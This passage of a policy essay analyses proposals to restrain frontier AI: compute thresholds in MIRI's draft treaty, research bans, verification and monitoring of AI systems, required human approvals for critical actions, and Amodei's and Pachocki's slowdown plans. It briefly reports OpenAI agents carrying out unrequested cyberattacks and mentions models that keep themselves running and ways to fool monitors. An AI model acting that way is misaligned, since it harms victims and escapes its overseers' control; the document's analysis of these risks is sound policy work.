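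Luuk illustrates this with a simulation in which an agent looks for useful ideas by testing them one at a time. A more intelligent agent picks a useful idea more often, but each test takes just as long. If one idea in ten is useful, an agent that recognises a useful idea 90 per cent of the time, and otherwise picks at random, succeeds on 91 per cent of its tests, compared with 19 per cent for an agent that recognises one only 10 per cent of the time. The better agent is nearly five times as fast, and would be at most nine times as fast however rare useful ideas were. When each test took 100 times as long, as it might in a laboratory, even an agent that always picked a useful idea needed about 900 units of time instead of 9.

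Bostrom has argued that a superintelligent system might need very few experiments, because it could infer a great deal from existing data. If he is right, filtering would be much less useful against very advanced systems. Luuk answers that reasoning produces a prediction, which still has to be checked. Physicists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964 but didn't detect it until 2012. However, someone planning harm doesn't need a physicist's level of certainty, and a guess that works one time in five might be enough.

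Luuk's own simulation also shows that lowering intelligence delays the agent in every scenario. He opposes it partly for practical reasons. A less intelligent model is less useful for everything, so developers will resist making one, and a rival can build a better model. A developer gives up much less by leaving out one dangerous subject, since most customers never ask about it.

The argument is weakest for work done entirely on computers, as Luuk concedes. Tests in such work, which includes hacking, can take a fraction of a second, so a system can quickly discover what its developer left out. For these cases Luuk relies on control, and recommends requiring separate approval, from a person or a physical key, before a system takes a critical action. In his simulation, required approvals cut the advantage of a highly intelligent agent over an ordinary one from 8.6 times to 2.8 times. A company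 can impose such approvals on its own systems, but not on a stranger who has downloaded an open-weight model.

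## The proposed international ban on frontier AI research

A developer who leaves one dangerous subject out of a model's training can still make the model more capable at everything else. In November 2025, four researchers at MIRI, which began keeping its own work secret in 2018, proposed a treaty to stop general progress too. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* is meant to prevent AI substantially smarter than people at every cognitive task. The researchers fear that nobody could control such a system and that it might cause human extinction. The ban would last until developers could build superintelligence safely, which might take decades.

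### What the draft would forbid

The United States and China would lead the coalition, and either could veto a change to its rules. A technical body would coordinate the inspections. The first rules limit training compute, counted in arithmetic operations (FLOP):

| Training run | Rule | Time on 16 H100 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed | Up to about a week |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Inspectors must approve and may monitor it | A week to two years |
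| Above 10^24 FLOP | Forbidden, with some exceptions | More than two years |
| Above 10^23 FLOP of further training for an existing model | Forbidden | More than ten weeks |

The H100 is an Nvidia chip widely used for AI, and the times assume that the chips run at half their maximum speed.

The upper limit is low enough that existing models already exceed it. DeepSeek used about 3 × 10^24 operations to train V3, and between 50 and 100 models had passed 10^24 by mid-2025. Many of these are open-weight models that can't be withdrawn, so the draft lets people keep running them but forbids large-scale further training. The drafters would have preferred to limit what models can do, but they chose to count operations because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it.

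A developer would have to submit its code and data for any run between the two main limits. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing and check that the code used only techniques on a whitelist. A developer could not use a new method at this scale until the technical body had added it to the whitelist. The body could allow larger runs for purposes such as safety tests, self-driving cars and medical technology. Owners would have to keep any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) in a monitored data centre.

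The draft also restricts four kinds of research:

- better methods of training general-purpose AI, if they would make it significantly more capable or dramatically cheaper to build
- ways to spread training over many sites, or otherwise to escape the limits on computing
- advances in manufacturing AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

A division of the technical body would sort this research into controlled and prohibited work. Scientists could continue controlled work if their government monitored it and let the division review it. Nobody could do, fund, teach or publish prohibited work. In the United States, the bans on teaching and publishing would face First Amendment obstacles.

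### Two borderline cases

Suppose a researcher finds a way to train chatbots to notice and correct their own mistakes. The chatbots would be safer because they would mislead people less often, but they would also solve harder problems. The draft restricts such research based on its effect and has no separate exception for safety work, so it would restrict the method if the gain in ability were significant. If the division prohibited the method, it would stop some of the safety research that the ban is supposed to allow time for. If it classed the method as controlled instead, safety researchers could go on making AI more capable. Nate Soares described the same difficulty when he announced MIRI's secrecy in 2018.

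Suppose a drug company trains a model to design proteins, a use the draft encourages. Its engineers discover a technique that cuts the cost of training by 90% and works equally well for chatbots. They have accidentally produced the know-how that the treaty is meant to prevent. This is realistic, since Google's researchers first developed the transformer for translating languages. The draft would require each country to set up a secure way to report and contain such discoveries. The research limit would have failed by then, and governments would need an access limit to keep the technique from spreading.

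A differently worded version of the treaty, on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is much broader. Its Article VIII restricts any improvement in the capability or efficiency of frontier models, and all research into kinds of AI other than machine learning. It would cover the self-correcting chatbot even if the improvement were slight. MIRI's draft would allow more of the harmless research, but officials would have to decide what "significantly" and "dramatically" mean, much as they have struggled to define gain-of-function research in biology.

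### Why a limit on computing needs a limit on research

The drafters admit that restricting research is controversial and normally a bad idea, but they think it is necessary here because better methods would gradually make the limits on computing useless. If the computing needed for a given ability falls to a third each year, a training run of *C* operations after *t* years produces as good a model as *C* × 3^*t* operations would today. After five years, a permitted run of 10^24 operations would match one of about 2.4 × 10^26 today (3^5 = 243). That exceeds the 10^26 threshold above which the US government briefly planned to control exports of closed models.

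The coalition could lower the limit to compensate. But to stop the best permitted model from becoming more capable, it would have to cut the limit to about 4 × 10^21 operations after five years. Sixteen H100s could complete such a run in three days, and the draft does not require anyone to monitor a cluster that small. Inspectors would have to look for smaller and smaller groups of chips, and eventually home computers. The drafters doubt that governments could monitor those and think it would be wrong to try.

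A threefold gain each year is at the low end of the published estimates. RAND's figure, a halving every eight months, is about 2.8 times a year. Peter Barnett, one of MIRI's drafters, gives a range of 3 to 60 times a year in *The Closing Window*. At 60 times a year, the 243-fold gain would take about 16 months instead of five years. With estimates this far apart, governments could not know how long a limit on computing alone would work.

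Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer alone cut the computing needed by a factor of about 7, which equals nearly two years of progress at the threefold rate. An approach other than today's neural networks might need so little computing that the limit would hardly affect it.

The proposed limit has probably lost some of its effect already, because the drafters based it on the methods of mid-2025. If methods have improved threefold a year since then, a training run of 10^24 operations in December 2026 produces about as good a model as a run of 4 × 10^24 did in mid-2025, and 4 × 10^24 is roughly what DeepSeek used for R1.

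### Checking that nobody does the research

Aaron Scher, another of the drafters, considers how governments could enforce a research limit in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, a paper from June 2026. He lists 28 possible measures in four groups:

| Aim | Measures | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Find secret projects | 8 | Rewards for whistleblowers, spying, search warrants, sting operations |
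| Watch known AI organisations | 12 | Resident auditors, automated review of code, advance approval of research plans |
| Check how declared chips are used | 5 | Looking for new methods in training runs, scanning what models write |
| Keep dangerous tools from spreading | 3 | Better security for existing algorithms and for models that can do research |

Five of these, such as teaching researchers the rules, do not check anything themselves but might make violations less likely.

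Few people can do this research, which would help inspectors. MIRI's draft puts the technical staff of the top AI companies at around 5,000, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Scher thinks tens of thousands is a reasonable estimate for everyone whose work would matter. Governments could interview many of these people and notice if a group of them suddenly left their jobs. Governments could also pay researchers to do something else, as an international centre did for former Soviet nuclear scientists from 1994. Article IX of *If Anyone Builds It* would go further by letting officials monitor researchers' whereabouts.

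Scher guesses that a legal ban would cut frontier research effort to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, because most people and companies obey the law, though he calls this figure speculative. It is least relevant to the most dangerous violators, because the law does not deter people whose own government orders them to break it, as happened in the Soviet biological weapons programme.

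Scher has most confidence in whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work as safeguards against secret projects. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects, and has paid them more than two billion dollars since 2010. A defector also revealed much about the Soviet programme. Inspections on demand have less of a track record. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member request one at short notice, but none ever has.

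Inspectors could also monitor chips, but much research needs very few of them. Scher cites a 2025 study in which Barnett examined the innovations behind two leading models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers had worked out about half of these innovations with less computing capacity than eight H100s provide. MIRI's draft exempts clusters up to twice that size, so a laboratory could have developed any innovation in that half without having its chips inspected. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every such cluster in the world.

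A small laboratory would still find it hard to tell which of its ideas mattered, because many methods that work in small experiments fail in large ones. A secret project would therefore eventually need large training runs. If the project used a declared data centre, inspectors might notice a technique that was not on the whitelist, so it would need a large secret one of its own. Scher considers secret data centres the most difficult problem for any research limit.

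For known companies, Scher prefers automated checks. An AI system could read all of a company's code and alert inspectors only if it found forbidden work, which would protect most trade secrets. But inspectors would have to be sure that the company had submitted all its code and had not found a way to fool the system. Some of these measures, including many of the checks on chips, still need much technical development.

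### When AI systems do the research

AI now does much of the work at the companies such a treaty would restrict. Claude had written more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic added to its products and systems by May 2026, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic Says AI Can Build Itself, Asks Rivals to Slow Down*. Anthropic's securities filing that October gave the share for September as over 90 per cent.

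Research involves deciding what to try and interpreting the results as well as writing code. In a September post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, the nonprofit METR, which evaluates AI systems, found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help.

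Such systems weaken a research limit because a secret project could run copies of a model instead of recruiting rare experts, who might refuse or talk, or whose absence might be noticed. The project would still need enough chips, but running a model takes far fewer than training one. According to *The Closing Window*, a leading model might need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. A hidden data centre much too small to train such a model could therefore still use one to look for better training methods.

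AI that can do research would also weaken access limits. Until now, someone who stole a training recipe has needed skilled engineers to use it, but such AI would provide some of that skill. It would also speed up independent rediscovery. In the earlier example of twenty teams, AI that doubled each team's rate would cut the expected wait from six months to three. Adding copies of the same model would help less than adding separate teams, because the copies would share blind spots.

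Scher argues that governments would face fewer legal and moral objections to closely monitoring AI systems than to closely monitoring people. Inspectors could scan everything that models write on declared chips, or allow those chips to run only approved models. However, a user might disguise forbidden research, and neither measure would affect chips that inspectors had not found. Another possibility is to make models bad at research, for example by limiting computer code to 5 per cent of their training data, but nobody can yet prove that a model lacks an ability.

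These changes also undermine part of MIRI's draft. In August 2025 it was not obvious to MIRI that anyone could advance AI much just by running existing models, so the draft lets people keep using them. Anthropic's figures now make it hard to assume that running them won't advance AI much. A treaty signed today would probably have to monitor how people use the best models as well as how they train new ones. MIRI wanted to avoid monitoring use because it is more intrusive and harder to do.

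### Failures that governments could not reverse

Barnett lists 15 developments that could prevent governments from restraining AI, and rates how hard each would be to reverse:

| Reversibility | Developments |
|---|---|
| Reversible | Chip owners defeat the monitoring; AI companies gain too much political influence; states refuse inspections; nobody enforces the rules |
| Difficult | Governments lose track of existing chips or of new production; developers learn to train across many small sites; research limits fail; society comes to depend on AI; power is spread among more states |
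| Almost impossible | Methods keep improving; a new approach needs much less training; someone trains a catastrophically dangerous model, publishes its weights, or releases one that can keep itself running |

The ratings are Barnett's judgment. He gave most of them because a government can readmit inspectors or start enforcing a rule again, but it cannot make people forget a better training method or prove to a rival that it has deleted every copy of a model.

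A research limit could fail if researchers moved to a country that refused to take part, or if a state kept inspectors out of its secret military programmes. That state would be unable to prove it was obeying the treaty, even if it was. Governments might be able to restore the limit afterwards, but the discoveries made in the meantime would remain, and someone could use them to train a dangerous model within the permitted amount of computing. If that model could do research, it would make the restored limit harder to maintain.

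Nobody knows how many hidden chips would be too many, and nobody can tell before training a model which abilities it will have, so governments could pass a point of no return without noticing. Barnett recommends that they start tracking AI chips, keep chip production concentrated in a few places, and pay for better monitoring technology. His argument is a good reason to prepare for a ban, but governments could accept it without wanting one yet, because none of these steps would stop any research today.

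### Objections to the ban

The drafters concede that a ban would mean giving up some of AI's benefits, but say that people could keep using existing models and that research on particular uses, such as finding drugs or modelling the climate, would continue. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, similarly argues that today's models could still transform science and medicine.

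Some benefits, though, come only from general progress. OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematical problems, but the models began to solve these only after they became better at predicting text in general, according to a company post quoted in The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026). A ban that took effect in November 2025 would probably have prevented this.

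The surveillance is another drawback. Officials would track researchers, foreign auditors would work inside companies, and software might record what employees do on their computers. Scher warns that bad actors could use such powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. The draft argues that continuing the race would be worse for freedom, because a company that built a superintelligence it could control might give between one and ten people unrivalled power. It also suggests keeping the surveillance powers narrow and under international control. But the ban would certainly bring surveillance to prevent a takeover that might never happen, so this argument will mostly persuade people who already expect superintelligence soon.

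A treaty could also reward cheaters, as the Biological Weapons Convention did, though MIRI's draft includes the inspections that the convention lacked. It provides for sanctions and, if those fail, other ways to disrupt a forbidden project. The drafters also argue that cheating would be self-defeating because an uncontrolled superintelligence would threaten the country that built it too. RAND's researchers made a similar argument about mirror bacteria, but that reasoning is less reliable for AI because a government that thought it could control a superintelligence would have an enormous incentive to build one.

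The drafters admit that leaders might suspect a secret project and have to choose between tolerating that risk and abandoning the treaty. They think a pause by one country would be even weaker. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

The draft also does not specify when the ban would end. It suggests some conditions, including a years-long record of success in making AI do what people intend, agreement that the methods would work for superintelligence, and strong protection against misuse, but leaves the details open. The drafters answer that nobody knows how hard the problem is, so governments should prepare for a long halt, which they could always shorten. But the United States and China would both have to agree to shorten it, so either could keep the ban in force unless the other withdrew. Researchers would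 also have to build their record of success mostly on existing models, although the drafters expect the hardest problems to appear only in more capable ones.

### Slowing down instead of stopping

In late 2026 the leaders of the two most prominent American AI companies proposed looser limits. On 22 November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested in a post called "Perplexity and Intelligence" that developers agree on limits for their models and promise not to cross each one until they had reached a particular milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a replacement for today's method of reading a model's chain of thought.

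The limits would depend partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next token of text, where lower is better. The Vanguard USA quotes OpenAI's figures as logarithms of perplexity, measured mainly on the company's own code. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and the model that began solving open mathematical problems about 0.76. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the probability that a model typically gave to the correct next token rose from about 37 per cent to 47 per cent. OpenAI expects more transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70, which corresponds to a probability of about 50 per cent.

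Such a limit has an important advantage over a limit on computing because it applies to the result of training. Better methods would not weaken it, even if they let a developer reach 0.70 with a tenth of the usual computing.

But Pachocki acknowledges that reasoning through a chain of thought makes a model more capable without lowering its perplexity. A company could stay within the limit and still greatly improve its model through the kind of training that produced DeepSeek's R1. He also notes that developers test on different text, so their scores are hard to compare. *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026) reported that he wants an industry standard to set a first limit and the conditions for going beyond it. He gave no figure for that limit and no starting date, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits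 on AI development*.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for slower progress in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he gave two reasons: AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, and a group of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers of later ones, but he now thinks researchers could use an extra year or two to make AI much safer.

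However, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on 30 November, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, expects great benefits from it, and believes that companies can build it safely. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei asserts this optimism more than he argues for it. The optimism is also Amodei's main disagreement with MIRI, whose drafters think that nobody yet knows how to make a superintelligence safe and that a year or two may not be nearly enough to find out.

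Amodei proposes laws that would require companies to assess risks, let the government block unsafe models, and give independent evaluators the same access as employees. Companies would also have to meet safety standards before training or releasing more capable models. His most specific limit is a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new frontier model may help build a better one. He compares the wait to a "control rod", the part of a nuclear reactor that slows the chain reaction (quoted in Gupta, *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*).

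A 90-day wait would allow at most about four rounds of self-improvement a year, however quickly the AI worked. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself, which would allow 26. The 14-day wait is unlikely to slow the company much, as The Straits Times reports that it has also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. During any wait, researchers could still use older models and study any subject. Training methods would therefore keep improving, and others could train better models with the same amount of computing.

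Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reported that safety experts criticized the plan, saying it would not stop the most dangerous advances. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a law to ban superintelligence completely.

Another problem with voluntary limits is that no company wants to slow down first. Rodriguez points out that OpenAI changed its safety framework in 2025 so that it could relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar safeguards. The evaluators that Amodei wants would help companies trust each other, but he says some forms of coordination would be legally difficult without the government's support.

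The two approaches differ most over China. MIRI's draft would have the United States give up its lead and share enforcement of a common ban. Amodei wants to coordinate with China on safety while staying ahead of it. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he supports limits on selling chips to China and stronger protection against theft and distillation. He would combine a mild research limit on American companies with strict access limits on Chinese ones. China has little reason to welcome that combination, which would make a joint ban harder to negotiate.

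Fist and Khan report in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?* that more than 1,300 employees of American AI companies signed a letter asking the government to help develop the tools for slowing automated AI research. Much of the monitoring needed for a slowdown would also be useful for a ban.

Neither the American nor the Chinese government has shown much interest in slowing down. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected Amodei's September proposal on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins", and that Xi Jinping called it a "Cold War playbook". On 29 September, Trump signed an accord on AI safety with the leaders of six American technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, but it relies on the industry to regulate itself. Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki* notes that Trump described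 the accord as "morally binding" rather than legally enforceable.
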